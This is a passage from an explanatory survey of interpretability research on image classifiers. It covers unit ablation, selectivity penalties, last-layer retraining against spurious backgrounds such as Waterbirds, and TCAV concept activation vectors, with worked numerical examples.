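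A unit's concept label can nevertheless help predict which class depends on it most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model on the units of three AlexNets to predict the class that would suffer most from a unit's removal, and tested it on two further AlexNets. The model was right for 38.67% of units when given each unit's IoU with every concept, and for 38.08% when given its selectivity for each class. Picking one of the 365 classes at random would be right 0.27% of the time. Zhou and colleagues write that concept matching did better than the other measures, but it beat class selectivity by only three of the 512 units in the two test networks (198 against 195), so these two scores are effectively equal.

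How much a network depends on single units also varies with its training. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to half the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, removing any one unit did much less damage, and Network Dissection matched far fewer units to concepts. Accuracy was only 2% lower. Single units in the layer below became more important to particular classes, which compensated for the change. Batch normalisation also made single units less important to particular classes, with about the same accuracy.

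### Removing and keeping the units behind one scene

In a 2020 study, Bau, Zhou and colleagues ran a stricter test. They took a VGG-16 network trained on Places365 and ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a given scene class. They ranked the units on the training pictures and measured the damage on different pictures, which avoids the circularity in the greedy search. They measured damage using balanced accuracy at telling that scene from all others, where guessing gives 50%.

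| Units of the layer still working | Ski resort against all other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The ranking used only the damage from switching units off, not their labels, yet the four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The drop in balanced accuracy from 81.4% to 53.5% is larger than it looks. If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, it finds about 63% of the ski resorts at 81.4% and about 7% at 53.5%.

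The same held for the other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left an average balanced accuracy of 53.0% over the 365 classes, while removing the other 492 lowered the intact network's average by only 3.6 points. For a typical scene, about 4% of the layer is nearly indispensable and nearly sufficient for telling that scene from the rest. The 20 units that pick out ski resorts are of little use for naming other scenes, which is why accuracy over all scenes fell to 2.1% when only those units were kept.

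For each unit, Bau and colleagues also counted the classes for which it was among the four most important units. Units important to many classes matched concepts best, and units important to one class or none had lower IoU scores. This fits the idea that a concept unit serves several classes. It may also explain why concept matching was a weaker predictor of the damage from switching off units in 2018, when Zhou and colleagues counted only the worst-hit class. The finding is the most direct support so far for the assumption that networks decide by the concepts they recognise, because the units that matched concepts best tended to be ones that many decisions depend on.

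This evidence still supports a claim about the unit, not about the concept it is labelled with. Labelled units often respond to pictures that do not contain their object, as the audits of bus and monarch detectors showed. If the "snow" unit also responds to white walls or clouds, removing it removes those responses too, and we cannot tell from the drop in accuracy which part of the signal the network used.

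Adversarial attacks provide further evidence. They change a picture in ways that people cannot see but that alter the network's answer. One attack turned a ski resort into a "bedroom". Units for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less, and units for beds, heads and sofas responded where there were no such objects. Across 1,000 attacked pictures, the units that changed most were those that ablation had found important to the original class or to the false one. The attacks were designed only to change the answer, so they identified the same units as ablation by a different method.

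### Training a network to do without selective units

Ablation removes a unit from a network that has already learned to work with it. It cannot show whether the network needed to learn such units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, addressed this by changing the training. They added the selectivity index to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × (average selectivity of the units)

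When α is negative, selectivity raises the loss, so training reduces selectivity; a positive α has the opposite effect. They averaged selectivity over the units in each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the output layer, which has to be selective for classes. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

| Network and pictures | Change in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
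| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times lower | none |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | about 2% lower |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | 0.5% lower |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | about 1% lower |

Raising selectivity reduced accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Even the weakest reward for selectivity lowered accuracy significantly, and a strong one reduced it to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the units had stopped activating, which can also produce a high selectivity index, and found that this did not explain the loss.

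A network could evade the penalty by moving its selectivity into combinations of units. Suppose there are only two classes, and unit A outputs 1 for bedrooms and 0 for kitchens, while unit B does the reverse. Both have a selectivity of 1. The network could replace them with P = A + B and Q = A + 2B. P outputs 1 for both classes, so its selectivity is 0. Q outputs 1 for bedrooms and 2 for kitchens, so its selectivity is 0.33. The next layer can still recover the original units exactly, as A = 2P − Q and B = Q − P. Average selectivity would drop from 1 to 0.17, but the network would still use the same two signals.

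Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. They first compared the layers of pairs of networks using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations and other reversible linear mixtures such as the one above. Penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, except at the weakest penalty on Tiny ImageNet. If the penalty had only mixed the units, these differences should have been equal. Next, they searched each layer for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. The highest selectivity they found fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had reduced selectivity in the combinations as well.

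In the second check, the best combinations were always more selective than the single units, as expected, and in the last two convolutional layers their selectivity was much the same whatever the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that closeness to the output layer weakens the penalty's effect. So near the output, a later layer could still read class-selective signals from combinations of units, though single units no longer carried them as clearly. The last convolutional layer is also where Zhou and Bau and their colleagues did the ablations described above. The training results therefore show that single units need not be selective, but not that a network can do without selective directions in its final layers.

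### Early layers, late layers and the first epoch

Why would training produce selective units that the finished network hardly needs? In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, tracked selectivity as ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 has an initial layer followed by four modules. Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch (one pass through the training pictures). It fell again within a few epochs in the first three modules but stayed high in the last.

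They then ablated units at different stages of the network, starting with the most selective. In the first three modules of the fully trained network, this did less damage than removing units at random, but in the last module it did more. Depth therefore explains part of the dispute, since the negative correlation of 2018 came from early layers, while the units whose removal ruined recognition of particular classes were in the last convolutional layer. It does not explain all of it, because Morcos and colleagues found no relationship in the later layers. They removed single units and measured the overall loss, whereas Ranadive and colleagues removed increasingly large groups and measured accuracy.

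A strong penalty on selectivity in the first three modules lowered accuracy throughout training when it applied from the start, but the network did almost as well as without it when the penalty began after one to five epochs. When the researchers applied the penalty at the start and lifted it after a few epochs, the network needed more than 20 epochs to recover. They did not penalize selectivity in the last module, so the results apply only to the earlier ones.

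Ranadive and colleagues propose that a network is nearly linear at the beginning of training, so later layers can pass on crude class signals from earlier ones. Once the network has learned better features, it no longer needs these signals, but the selective units remain. Early and late layers were highly similar in the first epochs and then became less so, which fits this account but does not prove it. If the account is right, a clear preference in an early or middle unit may reflect what the network did in its first epoch rather than what it does now.

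### A class is not a concept

Most of the studies described here measured selectivity for the classes the network outputs, while the assumption under test concerns concepts such as beds and snow. A unit can detect a concept perfectly and still have low class selectivity. Suppose a perfect bed detector averages 3 for bedrooms, hotel rooms, youth hostels and dormitories, and 0 for everything else. In a network with ten scene classes that include these four, its average over the nine classes other than its favourite is 9/9 = 1, so its selectivity is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. In a network with 365 classes, its average over the others is 9/364 = 0.025, and its selectivity is 0.98. A perfect window detector that averages 3 for half of the 365 scenes and 0 for the rest has a selectivity of only 0.33.

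A unit can therefore recognise a concept perfectly and still have low class selectivity, so a penalty on class selectivity need not remove concept detectors and could even favour those that many classes share. Leavitt and Morcos did not measure how well the units of their penalised networks matched concepts, so we can't tell whether the penalty removed concept detectors. The dropout experiment comes closer to testing concept units, because the number of units that matched a concept fell, with a small loss of accuracy. But Zhou and colleagues counted only single units, and combinations of units may still have represented the concepts, as Fong and Vedaldi's results suggest.

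In a later position paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe what people tend to assume when they look at pictures of a unit. They may assume that the picture represents what the unit does, that the unit handles a clearly separate part of the task, and that the unit is typical of the network. The ablations by Bau and colleagues support the second assumption for some units in one late layer, but give no reason to extend it to units that nobody has switched off.

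### Units that can stand in for each other

A selective unit may also seem unimportant because others do the same job, like the two identical bed detectors in the worked example. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, proposed this explanation for the results of Morcos and colleagues. They generated a picture that activated a chosen unit strongly while keeping the average response of the rest of its layer low. They then fed the picture back into the network and measured the share of units in the layer that responded to it more strongly than the chosen unit did. In their view, a high share means that other units can replace the chosen one.

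In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the selective units of the early layers had high shares, and this relationship weakened with depth. In the fully connected layer just before the output, the units were highly selective but their shares were mostly zero. This matches the pattern of selective units being dispensable early and needed late. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they found no clear relationship in VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. Their measure also compares the raw responses of different units, and a unit with larger weights may respond more strongly to almost anything. They did not switch off a unit together with its supposed replacements, which would have tested the explanation directly.

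Removing units in groups accounts for redundancy better than removing them one at a time. Leavitt and Morcos cite work by Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) in which selective units seemed unimportant when removed individually, but cumulative removal suggested they were beneficial. This fits the experiments of Bau and colleagues, where removing four units lowered accuracy on ski resorts most of the way to chance and removing 20 lowered it nearly all the way. Removing groups within one layer still misses redundancy elsewhere in the network. In the dropout experiment, for instance, some of the specialisation shifted to the layer below.

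### What a zero tells the next layer

Setting a unit to zero has two effects, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion removes the unit's information about the picture. Spoofing gives the later layers a false or unfamiliar signal, so they process the picture as if it were a different one or respond in a way they never did in training. Only the effect of deletion measures whether the network needs the unit's information.

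A small example separates them. Suppose a network answers "bedroom" when this score exceeds 1:

bedroom score = 2 × bed + U − 5

Suppose a unit U always outputs 5, and a picture with a bed gets a bedroom score of 2. If a researcher sets U to zero, the score falls to −3 and the network misses every bedroom. In an ablation study, U would then rank among the most important units for bedrooms. Setting U to its average of 5 instead changes nothing, which is the right result because U carries no information.

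Researchers have several replacements to choose from:

- **Zero** is the simplest, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, notes that it usually takes a network outside the conditions of its training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise calls zero an arbitrary value, with no reason to expect it to be neutral.
- **The mean** of the unit's responses removes the information about the picture, but the mean itself may be a value that the unit rarely takes.
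- **Resampling** puts in the unit's response to another, randomly chosen picture, so each value is one that really occurs.
- **Optimal ablation**, the proposal of Li and Janson, searches for the constant that does the least harm. If a network does worse with zero than with this constant, the excess cannot come from lost information, because neither value reveals anything about the picture.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model, in a task where it completes sentences with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing and 33.0% as much as setting the component to its mean, so most of the damage from zeroing came from spoofing.

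The language-model figures do not carry over directly to convolutional networks. Morcos and colleagues tried both replacements on CIFAR-10 and found that zero did significantly less damage than the mean, so they used zero throughout. The ReLU function is a likely reason. A bed-selective unit behind a ReLU can output zero for most pictures, so the next layer often receives zero when there is no bed. The unit's mean is a weak response that may seldom occur.

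This may bias the comparison between selective and unselective units. A unit that responds to nearly every picture rarely outputs zero, so zeroing it is more likely to confuse the later layers than zeroing a selective unit. Unselective units could then seem more important than they are, and some of the correlation of −0.428 could come from spoofing. Morcos and colleagues used zero for all their selectivity results, so their data cannot rule this out. The bias is less of a worry for the class-by-class results. Removing a bed unit harmed recognition of youth hostels and bedrooms, as expected if the network had lost its evidence of beds, whereas general confusion would have harmed many unrelated scenes.

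Deleting selective units does not always harm a network's performance. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that such deletions improved AlexNet's classification. Performance can rise when a deleted unit caused more errors on some classes than it prevented on others, so a gain does not prove that the unit played no part in the network's decisions.

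### Ablation studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments on image models have moved from single units to groups, learned features, whole components and individual weights. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes Topo-Omni, a model in which units with similar preferences cluster together, much as in the human visual cortex. Suppressing the 10% of units in its vision encoder that were most selective for faces impaired its recognition of faces, but suppressing the regions selective for bodies, scenes or objects barely affected face identification. Artificially activating a category-selective region biased the model's perception towards that category, whatever the picture showed.

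Mueller recommends this kind of test, in both directions and on groups of units, for overdetermined causes. The results link face selectivity to the model's output more firmly than a single ablation could. But Topo-Omni's design encourages clusters of similar units, and an ordinary convolutional network may spread the same information more widely.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) tested features spread over several units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's responses as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at a time. Sharma trained one on the last layer of a ConvNeXt that classified aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The autoencoder turned the 768 numbers at each of 49 positions into 8,192 possible features. Some of these responded mainly to recognisable parts, such as landing gear,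 cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings.

Sharma selected eight such features and set each to zero, either at the position where it was strongest or at all 49 positions, then converted the result back into the layer's activations. To separate the effect of the feature from that of the conversion, Sharma also ran the conversion with nothing removed and with a random feature removed. Sharma tested each feature only on the 50 image patches that activated it most, and concludes that the information behind a prediction is often distributed over several features and positions. The study is small, covering only eight hand-picked features in one network. But if information is spread like this, a clear label on one feature does not show that a prediction depends on it, even though the feature already combines several units.

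Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, ablated components of three models that find and name the objects in a picture. They set between 5% and 50% of a component's weights to zero, with 100 random choices of weights for each setting. In the oldest model, DETR, zeroing half of the weights in the encoder's attention layers, which build up the picture's features, lowered the classification score by 29 points. Doing the same to the decoder's self-attention had little effect and slightly improved classification. The newer models withstood several of these ablations better. The study does not test concepts, but it shows that models trained on the same pictures can differ greatly in which components they depend on, so a result from AlexNet or VGG-16 may not hold for a newer design.

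Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, found only a loose link between the size of a single weight and its importance in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet. The largest 10% of weights overlapped by at most about 25% with the 10% whose removal hurt accuracy most, compared with about 10% for unrelated rankings. People who shrink networks often assume that the largest weights are the important ones, and Zhou and colleagues had found that the total size of a unit's weights predicted the damage from removing it.

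Chen, Yin and colleagues then removed weights and retrained what was left, to test whether the rest of the network could learn to do without them. When they removed the largest 10%, accuracy after retraining stayed 10% to 20% below its original level. Nearly all of this lasting damage came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1%. When they removed other groups of large weights, retraining restored almost all of the accuracy. The damage measured immediately after an ablation therefore shows what the trained network uses, but it can greatly overstate what the network needs to solve the task.

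## When a network recognises the object but decides by the background

An ablation removes something the network has learned. Another test leaves every hidden unit unchanged and changes only the last layer, which computes class scores as weighted sums of hidden activity. If the answers improve, the hidden layer already contained the information needed for the better answers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, ran this test on networks that classified birds partly by the scenery behind them.

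### Birds on the wrong background

Their main test set, Waterbirds, comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Sagawa's team cut birds out of photographs along annotated outlines and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. The background therefore predicts the label in the training pictures but does not determine it, which makes it a spurious feature, while the bird is the core feature.

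| Group | Training pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |

(Kirichenko and colleagues give the same four sizes but match them to the wrong groups.)

In the test set, half of the birds of each type are on land and half on water. Average accuracy weights the four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background, by their shares of the training set. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. A network that used only the background would have an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

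Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, by minimising average error. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. It classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had probably memorised these exceptions.

### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues first tested whether such networks could still recognise the birds without the background. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on the original images and on the same birds against plain grey.

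| Training pictures | Worst group, usual test pictures | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on the matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on the matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on the matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network was trained without any pictures of birds on the wrong background, and it misclassified most of its worst group. When the scenery was removed, it did about as well as the network trained on balanced pictures. These networks do not inherently favour backgrounds, because when the researchers trained networks to classify the background instead, the bird became the misleading cue. When bird and background matched in 95% of the training pictures, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on the usual pictures and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds.

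The researchers then refitted the last layer, a procedure they call deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network on the skewed training set as usual.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others, which turn each picture into 2,048 numbers.
3. From held-out pictures, take the whole of the smallest group and equally many pictures from each of the other three. In this set of about 500 pictures, the background says nothing about the bird.
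4. Fit a new last layer to the 2,048 numbers by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random balanced sets and average the weights.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The average fell because it mostly reflects pictures with a matching background, where relying on the background helps. Sagawa and colleagues' Group DRO trains the whole network to reduce the worst group's error. It reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy, but it requires a background label for every training picture.

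The original network did not decide by the background alone, because its accuracy in the worst group would then have been near 0%, not 74.9%. In about three quarters of that group's pictures, the evidence from the bird outweighed the background. The gap between what a network recognised and what it used was wider in a test with coloured digits, where the colour matched the label in 99.5% of the training pictures. A small convolutional network scored 0% in its worst group, and 80.4% after the researchers refitted its last layer.

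The spurious background pushes the network towards a wrong answer, as Xie and colleagues suspected their misleading concepts did. Here, however, the researchers controlled the background themselves, so the evidence is more than a correlation.

### How new weights reverse a decision

Suppose the hidden layer has only two features. The bird feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and it is right for 90% of pictures. The background feature is +1 for water and −1 for land, and in the training pictures it agrees with the label 95% of the time. If the two features err independently and both types of bird are equally common, logistic regression gives each feature the weight ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often it agrees with the label. The network answers "waterbird" when the score is positive:

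old score = 2.2 × bird + 2.9 × background

In a balanced set, the background agrees with the label only half the time, so its weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0:

new score = 2.2 × bird + 0 × background

The table shows the scores for pictures in which the bird feature is right.

| Picture | Bird | Background | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +1 | +1 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Waterbird on land | +1 | −1 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
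| Landbird on water | −1 | +1 | 0.7 | −2.2 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 | −5.1 | −2.2 |

The hidden features are the same in both columns, but the answer changes for the two mismatched groups. With the old weights, the network always follows the background, so average accuracy is 95% and worst-group accuracy is 0%. With the new weights, accuracy is 90% in every group. The old weights were the best choice for the training set because the background was the more reliable cue there.

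Real networks have far more than two features, but Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar structure in a network trained on Waterbirds. The class score for a full picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This suggests the network processes the bird and background almost independently and adds the results at the end. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) derives a more general result for a simplified model of the data: the worst-group error depends on how strongly the output weights line up with the spurious difference and with the core difference.

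### Where the information about the bird came from

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that ordinary training teaches a network the core features even when it relies on spurious ones. Their own control experiments limit this conclusion for Waterbirds. When they refitted the last layer of a network trained only on ImageNet, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.7%. So most of the information about the birds was in the network before it was trained on the skewed pictures.

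The method failed on Waterbirds when the network was trained from random weights instead of being pretrained on ImageNet. Refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%, barely above the 50% that guessing gives. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the small training set of 4,795 pictures. The method worked better on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with about 163,000 training pictures, in which the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious feature. Refitting a network trained on CelebA from random weights raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%.

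Wherever the information came from, the last layer used it poorly. Training the Waterbirds network with eight different settings produced worst-group accuracies from 24.1% to 76.5%. Refitting the last layer raised these to between 88.0% and 93.1%, so the networks held nearly the same usable information even though their original decisions differed greatly.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* uses the same procedure, refitting the last layer, to compare how much core information different training methods leave in a network. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, it found that ordinary training leaves about as much as specialised methods such as Group DRO do.

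### What a network encodes without needing it

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested which features a hidden layer encodes, including features the task doesn't require. They controlled every feature of the pictures, each of which showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name one of the three features, then fitted linear probes to the upper layers to read out all three.

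Probes could read all three features well above chance even when the network's weights were still random. Colour was the easiest to read and texture the hardest. Training made the target feature easier to read and the other two harder, though both stayed above chance. A feature can be readable simply because the layers pass on part of the picture, so a successful probe does not show that training made the network sensitive to that feature.

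Hermann and Lampinen then made two features predict the label equally well. Colour was more readable than shape when these two were paired, and shape was more readable than texture, as in the untrained networks. Training sometimes made the less readable feature harder to read than it had been before, even though that feature predicted the label perfectly.

Their last experiment is the strongest evidence against the idea that the missing information is always in the hidden layer. They trained a small fully connected network on strings of 32 zeros and ones. One half of each string contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum can extract, and the other half a hard one, which requires combining several digits. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the network still relied mainly on the easy one even when it agreed only 80% of the time. Probes could read the hard feature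 reliably from the last hidden layer only when the network was using it, and more complex probes did little better. So when the network relied on the easy feature, no new last layer could recover the hard one.

Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit in images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1. The label depended on the bottom half, which showed one of a harder pair, such as 7 or 9, or a car or a truck. When the top half matched the label in every training picture, a ResNet-20 had 0% accuracy on its worst group. A new linear classifier fitted to its last convolutional layer still distinguished 7 from 9 with about 99% accuracy, but did poorly on cars and trucks.

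Refitting the last layer of a control network trained only on the top halves gave 92.5% for 7 and 9, so some of the success, though not all, came from general features that any digit classifier learns. For cars and trucks, the control reached 61.4%, doing about as well as the network that had seen them in training. When the top half matched the label in at most 99% of the training pictures, the network trained on both halves beat the control in all the tests, so a few exceptions in the training set were enough for it to learn something about the harder half.

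### Other networks and natural photographs

The method also works on networks that are not convolutional. Refitting the last layer of BERT, a language model, raised its worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7% on a test of whether two sentences contradict each other. The spurious feature in that test is words such as "no" and "never". In an ImageNet experiment with natural backgrounds, a ResNet-50 classified 92% of objects correctly on black backgrounds, but 86% when the researchers pasted the objects onto random backgrounds. Refitting the last layer on pictures with mixed backgrounds narrowed the gap, and the researchers repeated the experiment with a vision transformer.

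Refitting the last layer did less to reduce reliance on texture. When texture and shape conflict, ImageNet networks tend to go by texture, so they may classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. The ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of such conflicts, and in 34.0% after the researchers refitted its last layer on pictures with their textures replaced. A network trained entirely on those pictures did so in 81.4%. Most of the reliance on texture therefore seems to lie in the earlier layers, and new output weights cannot remove it.

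### Replications and revisions since 2025

The procedure needs pictures in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, and someone has to know what that feature is to collect them. Some later studies reported gains even when the held-out pictures were as unbalanced as the training set, which would remove this requirement. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested why by varying the ratio of minority to majority pictures from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, and comparing refitting the last layer with training the whole network on all the data.

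Refitting helped substantially only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set. Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier gains partly to this balance and partly to starting from weak networks. Their finding fits the two-feature example, where refitting on pictures with 95% matching backgrounds would give the background its weight of 2.9 again. It contradicts the idea that refitting has a special power to remove bias, but supports the view that the last layer's weights follow the statistics of the pictures used to fit them.

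*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports another weakness. The refitted networks did much worse on coloured digits when the make-up of the minority group differed between training and testing, and most of the methods tested lost accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species changed. The balanced pictures therefore also have to resemble the pictures the network will be used on. Some of the labels in Waterbirds are wrong, and Hill and colleagues left them uncorrected, as is standard.

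Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried the method with very little data. They trained ResNet-18s from random weights on about 800 pictures, in which the spurious feature matched the label 98% of the time, and refitted the last layer on eight pictures from each group. In one task, the network had to judge whether a small square was dark or bright, and the spurious feature was the brightness of the background. Worst-group accuracy rose only from 1.8% to 4.8%. In a task with tissue samples from two hospitals, it rose from 9.2% to 23.0%. In a third task, with microscope images of ovarian follicles and 93 pictures per group for refitting, it rose from 48.1% to 70.8%.

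These figures probably understate what the method can do. To keep the comparison with other methods fair, Delzer and Bender refitted on training pictures rather than held-out ones. In most cases the network already classified all 32 refitting pictures correctly, so there was almost no error left to correct.

They also suggest that simple features such as brightness may be easier to separate in earlier layers, where refitting the last layer cannot make use of them. Another result in the same study makes this unlikely to be the main reason. A second method used an image generator to alter pictures until the network changed its answer. A network trained on balanced data then relabelled the altered pictures, and the researchers refitted the last layer on the enlarged set. Worst-group accuracy on the squares rose from 1.8% to 88.3%. So the last hidden layer already contained the brightness of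 the square in a readable form, even though the network's decisions had followed the background almost completely. The first attempt failed because it lacked suitable pictures.

Two other methods in the comparison first find a direction in a layer that stands for the spurious feature, then remove it or train the network to be less sensitive to it. Each beat refitting the last layer in seven of the nine tests, measured by accuracy averaged over the four groups.

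## Finding a concept's direction in a layer and measuring the output's sensitivity to it

The two direction-based methods in Delzer and Bender's comparison use concept activation vectors as their directions. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced these vectors together with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a score for how a class's output responds when the hidden activity shifts slightly towards a concept. The method works on any trained network and any concept that someone can illustrate with pictures, and it needs neither edited photographs nor a unit that matches the concept.

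### How the score works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether stripes matter to the class "zebra".

1. Collect pictures of the concept, such as striped textures, and a set of random pictures.
2. Choose a hidden layer and record its activity for every picture. A layer with c feature maps of w by h numbers gives a list of w × h × c numbers per picture.
3. Fit a linear classifier, in other words a linear probe, that separates the two sets.
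4. Scale the list of weights to length 1. This is the concept activation vector v. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points to the striped side.
5. Take a photograph x of a zebra and compute the gradient of the zebra score h with respect to the layer's activity a(x). Multiply it by v, entry by entry, and add up the products:

   S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

6. Repeat step 5 for all the zebra photographs and count how often S is positive:

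   TCAV = (zebra photographs with S > 0) / (all zebra photographs)

S is a directional derivative, the rate at which the zebra score changes as the layer's activity starts to move along v. For example, in a layer with three numbers, if the gradient is (0.5, 2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0, 0.8), then S = 0.3 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.5, so a small step towards stripes lowers the zebra score for this photograph. The TCAV score is 1 if such a step raises the class score for every photograph and 0 if it does so for none.

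The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each picture's sensitivity S, so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. If only a weighted sum separates the layer from the class scores, the gradient is the same for every picture, and so is S. The TCAV score can then only be 0 or 1.

### Testing against random pictures

Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different set of random pictures each time. They use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless direction, and halve the significance threshold to allow for multiple tests. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

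The test checks whether the score differs consistently from 0.5, not whether the difference is large. Suppose the 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.1/√500 = 0.0045, so t = (0.52 − 0.5)/0.0045 ≈ 4.5. This is highly significant, even though a step towards the concept raises the class score in barely more than half of the photographs.

### What Kim and colleagues found

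In GoogLeNet and Inception-v3, the scores linked fire engines to red, zebras to stripes, dogsleds to huskies and aprons to women. They also linked dumbbells to arms, using only 30 web pictures per concept. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, later measured the link between zebras and stripes with a variant of the score that takes account of the size of S, and found values between 0.66 and 0.90 in four layers of InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet.

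Fitting common sense does not show that these results are right. Kim and colleagues ran a stricter test with pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that had a word written in them. They trained four networks, varying how often the word matched the picture, then tested each on pictures without words, where a network that relied on the words should fail. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, accuracy without words rose as the words became less reliable in training, and so did the TCAV score for the picture.

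They also showed heat maps from two of these networks to 50 online workers and asked how important the picture and the word were to the network. The workers identified the more important one only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

The captions experiment is valuable because it compares the score with the effect of removing something from the image. But it covers only four networks and three classes, and its "picture" concept came from photographs of the class itself. Distinguishing a cab from the word "cab" is also a much coarser task than measuring how much a bed, a window or a lamp contributes to "bedroom".

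### Reading a concept and writing it

The classifier in step 3 is trained to find the weights that best separate pictures with the concept from pictures without it. TCAV treats these weights as the direction in which the activity moves when the concept appears, but the two directions can differ greatly.

Take a layer with two units. Let s be the amount of bed in a picture and d its brightness. The first unit responds to both, and the second only to brightness:

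x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting the second unit from the first gives the bed signal, because x₁ − x₂ = s. The weights of this subtraction, (1, −1), are the reading direction. If an editor adds a bed without changing the brightness, so that s rises by 1, then x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ stays the same. The activity therefore moves along (1, 0), which is the concept's own direction, or writing direction.

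| Output | Gradient | True effect of raising s by 1 | Sensitivity along the reading direction | Sensitivity along the writing direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

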